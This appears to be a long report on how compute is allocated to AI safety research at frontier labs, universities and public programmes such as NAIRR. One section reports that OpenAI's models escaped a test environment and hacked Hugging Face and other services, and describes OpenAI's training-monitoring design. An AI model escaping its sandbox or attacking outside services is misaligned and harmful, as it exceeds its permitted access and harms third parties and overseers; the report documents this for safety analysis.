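Readers noticed that Finke had not searched a separate website where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts, so the count was too low for Anthropic, the company with the most surprising result. Another reader pointed out that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its frontier models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

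The same reader objected that frontier labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, a problem that a better search could not fix. Suppose a lab runs 6 safety projects and 94 capability projects, and publishes all of the safety work but only one in ten of the capability projects. Safety would then account for 6 percent of its projects but about 39 percent of its publications. A lab could appear more committed to safety just by publishing less of its other research. Publication counts are therefore much weaker evidence than Anthropic's figure, even though they cover more companies and years.

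Finke also said that personal contacts who did safety research at DeepMind seemed to report more difficulty in getting resources or permission to publish. This account is secondhand and gives no amounts, but it suggests that OpenAI's Superalignment team was not the only one to struggle.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A month before Anthropic published its figure, OpenAI published one for a different safety cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

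OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Right after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models on its research clusters in any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post, while smaller training jobs and tests continued.

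OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not say what it did with the chips that the paused runs would have used. It said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gave no figure. The pause is therefore not evidence that its safety researchers got more compute.

Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure computing environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. During those weeks, approved environments were as scarce as chips. Such priority can matter a lot to a research team, but a figure for the team's share of compute would not reflect it until the jobs were running.

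Anthropic did not follow with its own pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. A check that uses little compute runs on every token a model produces, and anything suspicious goes to automated investigators that use much more. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though this varied a lot from one job to another. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reported that the company would not bill customers for the monitoring.

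Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and monitors workloads that use 40 of them. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute those workloads need, it uses another 8 units. That is more than twice the 3 units that safety research would get if research took half of the lab's compute and safety received 6 percent of that half. It is also twice the 4 units that Larsen and Dean give to safety and other non-capability research in their example, and at least four times the share that the Superalignment team reportedly received.

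If the lab can't buy 8 more units, it has to take them from existing work. It could run the monitoring within the original 40 units, which would then cover about 33 units of work and 7 of monitoring. Or it could keep all 40 units for that work and take the 8 from other projects, possibly including safety research.

The 20 percent applies to inference, which is only part of the compute used in reinforcement learning. A lab uses inference to have the model attempt tasks, then uses more compute to adjust the model based on the results. In a hypothetical 100-unit run where the attempts take 60 units, monitoring adds 12 units, not 20. OpenAI's requirement applies to reinforcement learning and tests in which models can use tools, provided the model is at least as capable as one OpenAI calls Sol. For Astra, it extends to all inference with tools. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute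 this monitoring uses.

Overheads like this can fall quickly. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations with Claude for dangerous misuse, added 23.7 percent to the compute needed for inference when the company published them in early 2025. In January 2026, it described a new version that added about 1 percent. The reduction came largely from screening every conversation with a check of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, and sending only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier.

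OpenAI's monitoring has a similar design but uses far more compute, probably because its investigators examine an agent's whole sequence of actions, which can be much longer than a conversation. If OpenAI could also cut its overhead to 1 percent, monitoring 40 units of work would take 0.4 units instead of 8. That may not be possible, because monitoring agents is a different job from screening chats. But a lab's compute use on safeguards could fall by more than its entire compute budget for safety research just because its engineers found a more efficient method.

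### Why safeguards keep their compute in a shortage

The compute that safeguards need rises and falls with the amount of work they cover. If the lab in the example halved its monitored work from 40 units to 20, monitoring would need 4 units instead of 8, and the remaining work would be just as well protected. Safety research scales less neatly, because a project to understand how a model represents its goals may need the same number of experiments whether the lab has 100 units of compute or 85.

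Managers also can't save compute by dropping a safeguard that the lab requires before work can go ahead. Under OpenAI's rules, a team that trains a sufficiently capable model with tools has to monitor it. Without compute for monitoring, the training can't go ahead, so the people who want the training run have a reason to find that compute even if they have no interest in safety.

Other teams do not depend on safety research in this way. At OpenAI, the researchers working on frontier models could continue whether or not the Superalignment team received its chips. They would have had a reason to argue for the team's compute if OpenAI had refused to start a training run until the team received it.

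The condition changes how much compute managers save when they make cuts. Cancelling 10 units of monitored work frees 12 units, because the monitoring goes too, while cancelling 10 units of unmonitored research frees only 10. Managers therefore have slightly less reason to cut work outside the rules, including some safety research. Safety research also uses too little compute for cutting it to solve a serious shortage. If the lab in the example lost 15 units and cancelled all 3 units of its safety research, it would still have to save 12 more.

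But managers tend to ask every team to give something up rather than look for a single cut that solves the whole problem, and a team doing long-range safety research is badly placed to refuse. Losing 1 unit would take away a third of that team's compute while saving the lab little.

Safeguards may also use up part of safety researchers' own compute quotas. OpenAI's requirement covers tests in which capable models use tools, which teams that study how agents misbehave need to run. If the 20 percent overhead comes out of a team's quota, 100 units of compute allow only about 83 units of experiments. OpenAI has not said whether the overhead comes from the quota of the team that runs a job or from a central budget.

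A safeguard is assured of compute only as long as the rule requiring it stays in place. OpenAI can change its monitoring requirement, for instance by raising the level of capability at which it applies. But to loosen the requirement, OpenAI would have to deliberately change a published policy, which it did not have to do when it turned down the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

The difference also affects how a lab should report its safety compute. Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute used 8 for monitoring and 3 for safety research, and reported the total as 11 percent. A year later, it might use 12 units to monitor 60 units of work and only 1 for research. Its reported share would have risen to 13 percent while its safety researchers lost two thirds of their compute. Because Anthropic left safeguard classifiers out of its 6 percent, growth in those classifiers can't hide a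 cut to research.

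## University researchers in the 2023 shortage and since

Unlike safety teams, which compete for chips their employer already has, university researchers must first get access to chips, which was hard in 2023. That April, IT Brew (2023) cited interviews by The Information about renting GPU servers from the largest cloud companies. Naveen Rao, who ran the AI company MosaicML, said waits had reached months. An engineer at a venture capital firm said customers could not get servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. The cloud companies also rented out servers on an always-on basis, so many servers sat idle while other customers waited.

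Those terms suit a company that runs a product around the clock. A doctoral student may need eight GPUs for a week and then none for a month, and few grants will pay for GPUs during the month they sit idle.

Buying was no easier. According to the Deccan Herald, startups and researchers were "scrambling" because they lacked the relationships and spending power of bigger customers, and some entrepreneurs were bringing startups and research groups together to buy and share a cluster. Nvidia did not publish its waiting list, so it is unclear how far down universities were.

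In an online discussion started by a user called South-Conference-395, one anonymous researcher described how access to compute had affected their work. In 2022 the researcher got access to a single RTX 3090, a card designed for video games. They also had a three-month grant of time on an A100, the data-center chip that came before the H100, and could rent some GPUs by the hour from a local academic provider. Later the university bought a server with eight H100s, which the group could try for a month. The researcher said the biggest leaps had come when compute was not a problem.

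Rich universities did much better and could get H100s despite the shortage. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported in November that Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, was adding H100s to its cluster. The Harvard Gazette put the purchase at 384. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives a price of about $30,000 a chip. At that price, Harvard's chips alone would have cost about $11.5 million. Princeton bought 300, mainly with money from its endowment, according to Data Center Dynamics.

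Published counts of Stanford's GPUs vary widely. Sumability's *As Big Tech Dominates AI, Academics Face Widening Resource and Talent Gaps* gives Stanford 68 GPUs and Meta 350,000. TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That* gives Stanford 300 and Microsoft a planned 1.8 million. Stanford now lists 248 H100s in its shared cluster, Marlowe, which has more than 500 research accounts, or about half a GPU for each. But NVIDIA's *Stanford’s DGX SuperPOD Marlowe Helps Researchers Scale AI and Data-Driven Discovery* says Stanford's systems together deliver more than 18 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 2,050 GPUs running continuously. The lower counts probably cover a single group or cluster. Even 2,050 GPUs would be about 0.6 percent of the number given for Meta.

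### What "academic hardware" meant in 2024

In April 2024, near the end of the first shortage, Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries about the compute available to them. About 60 percent were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to any H100s, then the newest data-center chip.

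Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Some complained about queues. One said they could last two or three days, and another said they grew much longer before conference deadlines. Forty-one percent could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of the model they can work with.

Renting was rarely an option, because 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues show why universities prefer to own their hardware. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. If both ran constantly for all five years, the owned machine would cost about 57 cents per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff, and the rented one $1.86. But researchers who rely on owned machines are limited to what their university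 has bought, and they can't quickly add more in a shortage.

The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people who were short of chips may have been more likely to answer. The sample was also small, at fifty people. Still, the figure of four GPUs agrees with later evidence from published papers.

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long academics would need to pre-train a model, meaning to train it from scratch on a large body of data. They timed a few training steps on each set of chips, using different ways of saving memory, and calculated the full training time from the fastest result. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of open language models made for research. The prices are for buying the whole machine.

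| Model size (parameters) | Four RTX 3090s, about $13,000 | Four A100s, about $85,000 | Eight H100s, about $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days |

The Brown team considered it good news that four A100s could train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Pythia's developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Without the team's optimizations, the four A100s would have needed 41 days. A group that can wait a few weeks can therefore pre-train a small model, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is still small for a language model, would take more than five months on the same four chips.

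### A gap older than the shortage

The gap between universities and companies predates the shortage. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called it the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and universities in the world's top 50 had increased their presence at these conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off.

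*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined who trained 650 notable models. It classed a model as large-scale if it was in the top quarter of its contemporaries by compute. Academic labs' share of large-scale models fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone produced 81 percent. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion parameters, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. Most of this shift toward companies happened before the 2023 shortage.

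Rising costs explain much of the change. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, says that Google spent less than $1,000 to build its first transformer model in 2017 and almost $200 million on compute for Gemini Ultra in 2023. But more chips would not close the whole gap. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large training runs also need engineers who specialize in running big clusters, and university groups rarely have them. Academics also study a wider range of problems, some of which need little compute.

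*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared high-performance computing (HPC) at more than 50 leading US institutions with that of national laboratories and companies. It put annual growth in capacity between 2020 and 2025 at 17.8 percent for universities, about 43 percent for the national systems and about 78 percent for industry. Over five years, those rates multiply capacity by about 2.3, 6 and 18. At those rates, a university with a tenth of a company's capacity in 2020 would have had a little over 1 percent of the company's capacity by 2025.

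However, these rates are rough. Chips do far more operations per second with low-precision numbers, which are adequate for AI but not for most physics simulations. Shu and colleagues give low-precision speeds for their industrial examples, while their university and national figures mostly come from a high-precision test. Nvidia's Eos machine is rated at 18.4 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) at low precision but reached 0.12 on the high-precision test, about 150 times less. The national rate also conflicts with their statement that those systems doubled in speed about every 18 months, which would be 59 percent growth a year.

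For frontier labs, however, 78 percent annual growth is probably too low an estimate. OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled each year, and five years at that pace would multiply it by 243. Universities are clearly falling behind, but the eightfold figure (18 divided by 2.3) is not a reliable measure of how far.

### The position in 2026

The direct evidence on academics' chips has not kept up with the market. In November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on the survey from April 2024 to describe academics' access to GPUs. The survey was done before the second shortage began.

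Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences held between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they multiplied the number of GPUs by the chip's top speed. The median rose almost fourteenfold, from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025.

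That is much faster than the 2.3-fold growth in university capacity, but the two figures measure different things. Campus clusters serve every science and still contain many ordinary processors, while Chen and colleagues counted only GPUs at the precision AI uses. Their sample also includes papers from companies, which tend to report more powerful hardware, and only 39 percent of all the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs.

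The median paper in 2025 used chips with a combined speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equivalent to four A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. H100s had started to appear in papers but were not yet the most common chip.

Using old chips gives academics some protection from the 2026 shortage. At the median posted prices of November 2026, $100,000 rents about 18,000 hours on the newest chips but about 62,000 hours on chips from 2020 to 2023. For the many academics without a cloud budget, the timing of their university's last hardware purchase matters more. Campus clusters last three to five years, according to Shu and colleagues, so a university that bought new machines during the 2025 lull can wait until at least 2028, while one whose machines wore out in 2026 has to buy during the shortage.

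Research funding is also becoming less evenly spread. Allen and Taufer report that the best-funded tenth of US computing departments with PhD programs each spent at least $45.5 million on research in the latest year, up from $28.5 million a year earlier, while spending near the bottom hardly changed. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic computing, made about 20 percent fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year and accepted 19 percent of proposals, down from 26 percent. Fewer researchers can therefore expect a grant that would pay for chips.

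Even the largest academic projects are small by industry standards. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-year, $457 million federal commitment to a computing facility in Texas as the largest for academic computing in US history. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends that much on compute in a little over four days.

### How academics adapted

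Most academics have stayed in the field by working on models that companies have already trained. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight major conferences between 2022 and 2024 for work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. Such papers rose from 2 percent of the total in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. Academics were senior authors on about three quarters of the foundation model papers they examined.

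The median paper used four GPUs, the same number as in the Brown survey. Nearly half of the papers studied inference. Another 36 percent covered adapting a trained model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples). Only 13 percent covered pre-training, the one stage where papers reported significantly more GPUs. Llama, Meta's family of models, was the most popular choice. Its weights are open, so anyone can download the trained model, look inside it and change it.

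The true median may be a little higher than four GPUs. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, and for 46 percent of the 140 papers they could compare, the first author had used more GPUs than they reported in the paper. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments that were left out of the paper.

Academics had done something similar with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. The approach works well as long as companies keep releasing good models. It also lets companies influence what academics study, because a model that anyone can download attracts far more research than one that outsiders can't inspect.

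Some academics pay to use a company's model over the internet instead of getting their own GPUs. Chen and colleagues point out that a study done this way can depend on a great deal of compute without reporting any. These researchers need money for tokens, and they have to accept the company's usage limits and whatever it chooses to reveal about the model.

Other academics get access to better hardware by working with a company. Collaborations between universities and industry have produced about a fifth of large-scale models since 2012, compared with less than a tenth in the early 2000s. These collaborations are awkward for safety research, because an academic may want to publish something the company would prefer to keep quiet.

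Academics may also be moving toward theory and other topics that need little compute. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the 25 largest areas of machine learning and found that purely academic teams wrote a smaller share of the papers in areas where abstracts used more words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". But that share would also fall if companies moved into those areas and no academics left.

Academics have still done influential work. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most GPU power had 84 to 90 percent of the total power but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations between 2020 and 2023. After they allowed for topic, year and team size, ten times as much GPU power moved a paper up by only 3.5 places in a ranking of 100. However, they could only compare completed papers, so their data would not include an idea that a student dropped because it needed 500 GPUs.

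### Is compute really what holds academics back?

The best-known evidence that it isn't comes from a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from AI researchers in the United States. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29 percent in industry. CSET ran the survey between late spring and July 2022, months before ChatGPT and the first shortage.

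Respondents thought that talent mattered more than compute. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90 percent said that talent had been very or extremely important to its success, and 52 percent said the same about large amounts of compute. If their project's budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

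Gelles and colleagues found little difference between academia and industry. Academics spent less money on compute but reported about as many GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project. They were more likely to say their needs had grown faster than their access, but were no more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade. Most did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry, according to CSET.

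An hour on a gaming card and an hour on a data-center chip both count as one GPU-hour, though, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use slower chips. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the hardware in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021 and found that teams with industry authors reported setups about five times as powerful as those of other teams. The CSET survey's "industry" category also includes many companies that are nothing like OpenAI. *Video Understanding* (2026), a thesis with reflections on working in both academia and industry, argues that people exaggerate how freely company researchers can work.

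The more serious problem is that researchers choose projects they can do with the compute they have. One respondent told CSET, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Suppose that 80 out of 100 researchers pick problems that fit on four GPUs, and the other 20 attempt bigger ones and run out of compute. In a survey on whether a lack of compute had stopped a project, 20 percent would say yes. Yet many of the other 80 researchers might have chosen different problems if they had had 400 GPUs.

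Some of CSET's own results suggest this was happening. Although 43 percent of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised one. The heaviest compute users worried most about getting enough, and academics among them worried most of all. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers may sort themselves into fields that need more or less compute. That doesn't prove that light users feel held back, because some prefer problems that need few chips, and more compute would not change their work.

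Most respondents to the Brown survey were dissatisfied with their clusters, and Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the majority would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. But the survey asked only about compute, so it can't show whether respondents would have preferred another colleague to more hardware.

When CSET surveyed researchers in 2022, about one paper in fifty at the major conferences was about foundation models. Two years later, it was one in three. Researchers who work on these models are the most likely to run short of compute. They were a minority in 2022, and there are probably many more of them now.

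Spending on talent is also becoming harder to separate from spending on compute. The nine AI agents in Anthropic's safety experiment used about $18,000 of compute, a little less than the price of one A100 in 2024. A professor who would once have spent extra money on a research assistant might now spend some of it on tokens for AI agents, and CSET would have counted that spending as compute.

In 2022, compute was probably not the main limit for AI researchers as a whole, though it already was for those who wanted to train large models. It has since become a more plausible main limit for everyone else who works on those models. Repeating the CSET survey would settle much of this, particularly if it included a question about which projects people would start with a hundred times as much compute.

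### Which safety questions need frontier scale?

Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute to support work that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability, safety and outside scrutiny of large models. Some of this work needs very little compute. The amount depends on whether the question is about a method, how training shapes a model, or what the most capable models do.

Small open models are often the best place to develop a method. To test whether an interpretability technique can find a hidden goal, a researcher can fine-tune a small model to have one, then check whether the technique finds it. The same test is less clean on a commercial model because nobody knows the right answer. Failure on a model with a billion parameters is a good reason to doubt the technique, but one that works still has to be tried on a bigger model.

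Studying how training shapes behavior takes more compute, because the researcher has to train several models and compare them. To test whether removing some material from the training data makes a model safer, a group might train three models with the material and three without it, since results vary from run to run. By the Brown team's estimates, six runs on four A100s would take 108 days with 1 billion parameters and 1,020 days with 6.9 billion. A university group could manage the smaller version. It could also fine-tune existing models, which takes much less compute, but that wouldn't show what happens when a model is trained on the data from the start.

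Without experiments like these, mistakes can last for years. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a vision model from 2021. Researchers at first credited its success to its training objective, and it took about three years for controlled experiments to show that they had given the objective too much credit. If a lab credits the wrong part of its training for making a model safe, outsiders could take just as long to find out.

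Other dangers appear only in capable models. A small model that never deceives its users over a long task may lack the ability to do so. Researchers who want to study such behavior need a model capable of it, and the largest open-weight models may be good enough. But a model normally takes up two bytes of memory per parameter, so one with 600 billion parameters would need 1,200 gigabytes, while four A100s have 320. Holding the model would take at least 15 A100s, and running it would take more memory still. That means two machines with a fast connection, which many universities don't have. Researchers can compress the model to about a quarter of its size so that it just fits on four A100s, but compression slightly changes the model they are studying.

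Researchers can avoid the memory problem by paying to use the model over the internet. This is enough for testing a model's behavior, but not for most interpretability research, which needs access to the model's internal computations.

Researchers can also study models of several sizes and look for a trend. The Pythia models in the table cover a 43-fold range in size. If a safety technique works a little less well with each step up in size, researchers can guess how it would do on a frontier model, but the guess could be badly wrong if something changes abruptly at a size they never tested. OpenAI's Superalignment team could check its weak-to-strong method on GPT-4 because OpenAI owned the model.

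Universities can't study a few questions on their own. Only a lab can study how its largest training run changes a model along the way, or test safety measures on a model before anyone outside has seen it. Only a frontier lab could carry out Leike's plan to run automated alignment researchers on a large scale, because that takes a significant part of such a lab's compute. The main obstacle to the first two is access to the model, since even a university with 10,000 spare GPUs would need the lab to share it.

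A shortage therefore does the most damage to safety research in the middle of this range, where a group has an open model and needs perhaps 16 to several hundred GPUs for a few weeks. Most departments don't own that many, and most grants wouldn't cover renting them, but a frontier lab would consider it a tiny amount. Six runs with 6.9 billion parameters would take about 37,000 H100-hours, which at $1.60 an hour is about $59,000, less than Anthropic spends on compute in a minute.

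## Public computing programmes for researchers

A safety experiment that needs 37,000 H100-hours is too big for most university departments but small for a government. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), is the main US program for providing researchers with computing capacity on that scale. It offers time on federally funded supercomputers, as well as cloud time, software and API credits that companies donate.

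NAIRR began with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force. According to NSF, the task force started work in June 2021 and dissolved in April 2023, after proposing that the government build NAIRR in phases. President Biden's executive order on AI then led to a pilot, which NSF opened in January 2024 and planned to run for two years.

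### Who supplies the computing power

Most of the NAIRR pilot's initial capacity came from a single old machine. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 CSET blog post, puts the combined top speed of the pilot's six public computing resources at 3.77 exaflops, which it equates to about 5,000 H100s. That conversion fits a slower version of the H100. The version that large AI clusters use performs 989 trillion operations per second, which makes the total equivalent to about 3,800 H100s.

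Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, accounted for 87.5 percent of that capacity, and the laboratory planned to retire it in October 2024. The other five resources together had less capacity than 500 H100 GPUs.

NAIRR also gets only part of these machines' time, because physicists, chemists and others use them too. CSET estimated that AI projects had received 3.2 yottaflops (3.2 million billion billion operations) by June 2024. That is about 900,000 H100-hours, or what 100 H100s could do in a year at full speed. CSET left out some hours that NAIRR had not assigned to a particular machine, so the true figure was somewhat higher.

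Newer machines have since replaced some of the capacity Summit provided. In January 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed about 3,500 GPUs on federally supported systems, which no longer included Summit. About 1,360 were H100s or closely related models, and most of the rest were A100s and older models. All the listed GPUs together equal about 1,800 H100s, counting an A100 as roughly a third of an H100 and a V100, released in 2017, as an eighth.

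Companies' donations may have provided more computing time than the public machines. NVIDIA pledged $30 million, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. FedTech (2024) put NVIDIA's first offering at 1,000 node-months. At the usual eight GPUs per node, that is about 5.8 million GPU-hours. Even if all the chips were A100s, this would equal 1.8 million H100-hours, twice what CSET found the public machines had provided by June 2024. The cloud company Voltage Park later gave NSF another million H100-hours for the pilot.

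### How researchers apply and what they get

Applicants must work at an eligible organization in the United States, and their project must involve AI. They write a proposal of up to three pages with a detailed estimate of the computing they need, and at least two reviewers assess it. A committee then matches successful projects to machines, and it may give them less computing than they requested if too little is available. Dahan and colleagues say applicants hear back within three months, and successful ones need another one to three weeks to get started. Successful applicants must use their allocation within 12 months and make their results openly available.

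Researchers who need to test their code first can apply for a smaller start-up allocation, which lasts up to three months. Reviewers decide on these applications within two weeks.

The matching committee includes a representative of every organization that supplies resources. Applicants who want to keep their proposals hidden from companies must request only government-funded resources. A researcher who wants to use OpenAI's donated credits to look for flaws in OpenAI's models therefore can't hide the plan from OpenAI. This matters less for research on open models, because they can run on public machines.

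The NAIRR Pilot sets no upper limit on requests, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but some awards are small. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes one grant of 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas. Even if each hour covered a whole machine with three A100s, the grant would provide less than 5,000 H100-hours, about an eighth of what the 37,000-hour experiment needs.

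NVIDIA's donation comes in larger allocations. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a summary of a June 2026 post by the company, says projects get at least four DGX nodes for at least a month. That minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, so two months on H100s would be enough for the experiment. The donation therefore suits mid-sized safety research particularly well.

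### How far demand exceeds supply

The pilot was short of capacity from its first round. In May 2024 it supported 35 projects, 27 of them on NSF-funded systems, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that reviewers had rated 50 projects positively, but that NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said there were not enough resources for all of them.

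Later in the pilot, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved about 350. An approval rate near 58 percent would be three times NSF's rate for grant proposals in the 2025 fiscal year. But some requests may still have been under review, and a project counts as approved even if it receives less computing time than requested.

By September 2026, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Counts of approved projects leave out researchers who never apply because they expect to receive too little compute. To measure the shortage properly, NSF would have to publish the hours that applicants requested and received.

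### Does safety research get priority?

NAIRR has always welcomed safety research but has not reserved any of its general capacity for it. CSET said the pilot was intended "particularly" for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In May 2024, the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) listed "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" among the focus areas. By January 2026, the closest focus area combined AI for scientific discovery with "AI interpretability, security and trust".

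The change in wording probably matters little to interpretability researchers, whose work fits the new description just as well. Researchers studying whether models deceive their users might have to present their work as research on trust. Under both versions, safety projects compete with projects on many other subjects, and reviewers also consider how ready and feasible a project is.

One donation, of up to $1 million in credits from OpenAI, is reserved for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. That is a fiftieth of what NVIDIA and Microsoft pledged together, though the three pledges cover different services. Anthropic offered 10 researchers access to its Claude model for projects related to climate change.

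NSF has not published the share of the hours that went to safety research, but it has described individual projects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether attackers could get AI coding assistants to insert hidden malicious code. It also describes the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which uses the DeltaAI cluster to let researchers study the internal computations of large language models. One cluster can hold a model too large for a university group's own GPUs, and many groups can run experiments on that model.

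### Funding and legal status in late 2026

Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF kept it going. According to FedScoop, it had also continued after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). They will operate a national portal, support users and coordinate the organizations that supply resources. The award can't pay for new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR now has long-term money for staff, but its chips must still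 come from other budgets or from donors.

Congress has been considering a law to establish NAIRR since 2023. The House version, the CREATE AI Act, had passed the full House Science Committee by June 2026, according to the committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). NAIRR still had no permanent legal status that September, MeriTalk reported. The House bill would not guarantee more chips, because it would fund NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations, according to an earlier MeriTalk article.

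NSF's budget is also uncertain. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration asked Congress for about $4 billion for the agency, less than half of the $8.75 billion Congress approved for 2026. Congress may reject the cut, as it did a year earlier, when the administration requested $3.9 billion. These totals come from ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The 2027 request includes $655 million for AI, down from $965 million in 2025, and supports moving NAIRR beyond the pilot.

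A machine planned for the $457 million computing facility in Texas would have about 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, each with roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s. Its total of about 10,000 H100-equivalents would be more than five times that of the systems on the January 2026 list, but scientists in every field will share it. NSF has also started a $100 million program for regional AI computing, which will initially support 10 hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

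### Britain, the European Union and New York

Britain has more public AI computing than NAIRR provides, despite having about a fifth of the US population. Its AI Research Resource opened with two machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which entered full service in July 2025, has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each with a GPU comparable to an H100. Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Researchers apply for free computing time through public calls. In January 2025, the government set a goal of expanding the resource twentyfold by 2030.

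Britain has also come closest to giving safety work priority. In November 2023, the government promised what is now the UK AI Security Institute priority access to public computing resources. That helps a government evaluator but not academics directly. In 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which offers outside researchers grants and donated cloud credits for alignment research.

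The European Union's AI Factories combine supercomputers with training and technical support. By October 2025, the EU had selected 19. Their four largest machines at the time were JUPITER in Germany, Leonardo in Italy, LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200 chips. The EU shares these machines with the countries that helped pay for them. Startups and small companies can apply for free computing time through different tracks, based on how much they need, and scientists apply through separate calls. The tracks don't set aside a share for safety research.

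Some US states have started their own programmes. OpenMined's *Two Years In* names New York's Empire AI as a leading example. State money and private donations pay for Empire AI, and only researchers at its member institutions can use it. It began in 2024 with roughly 100 H100s and has since ordered newer chips. It has no general allocation for safety research either.

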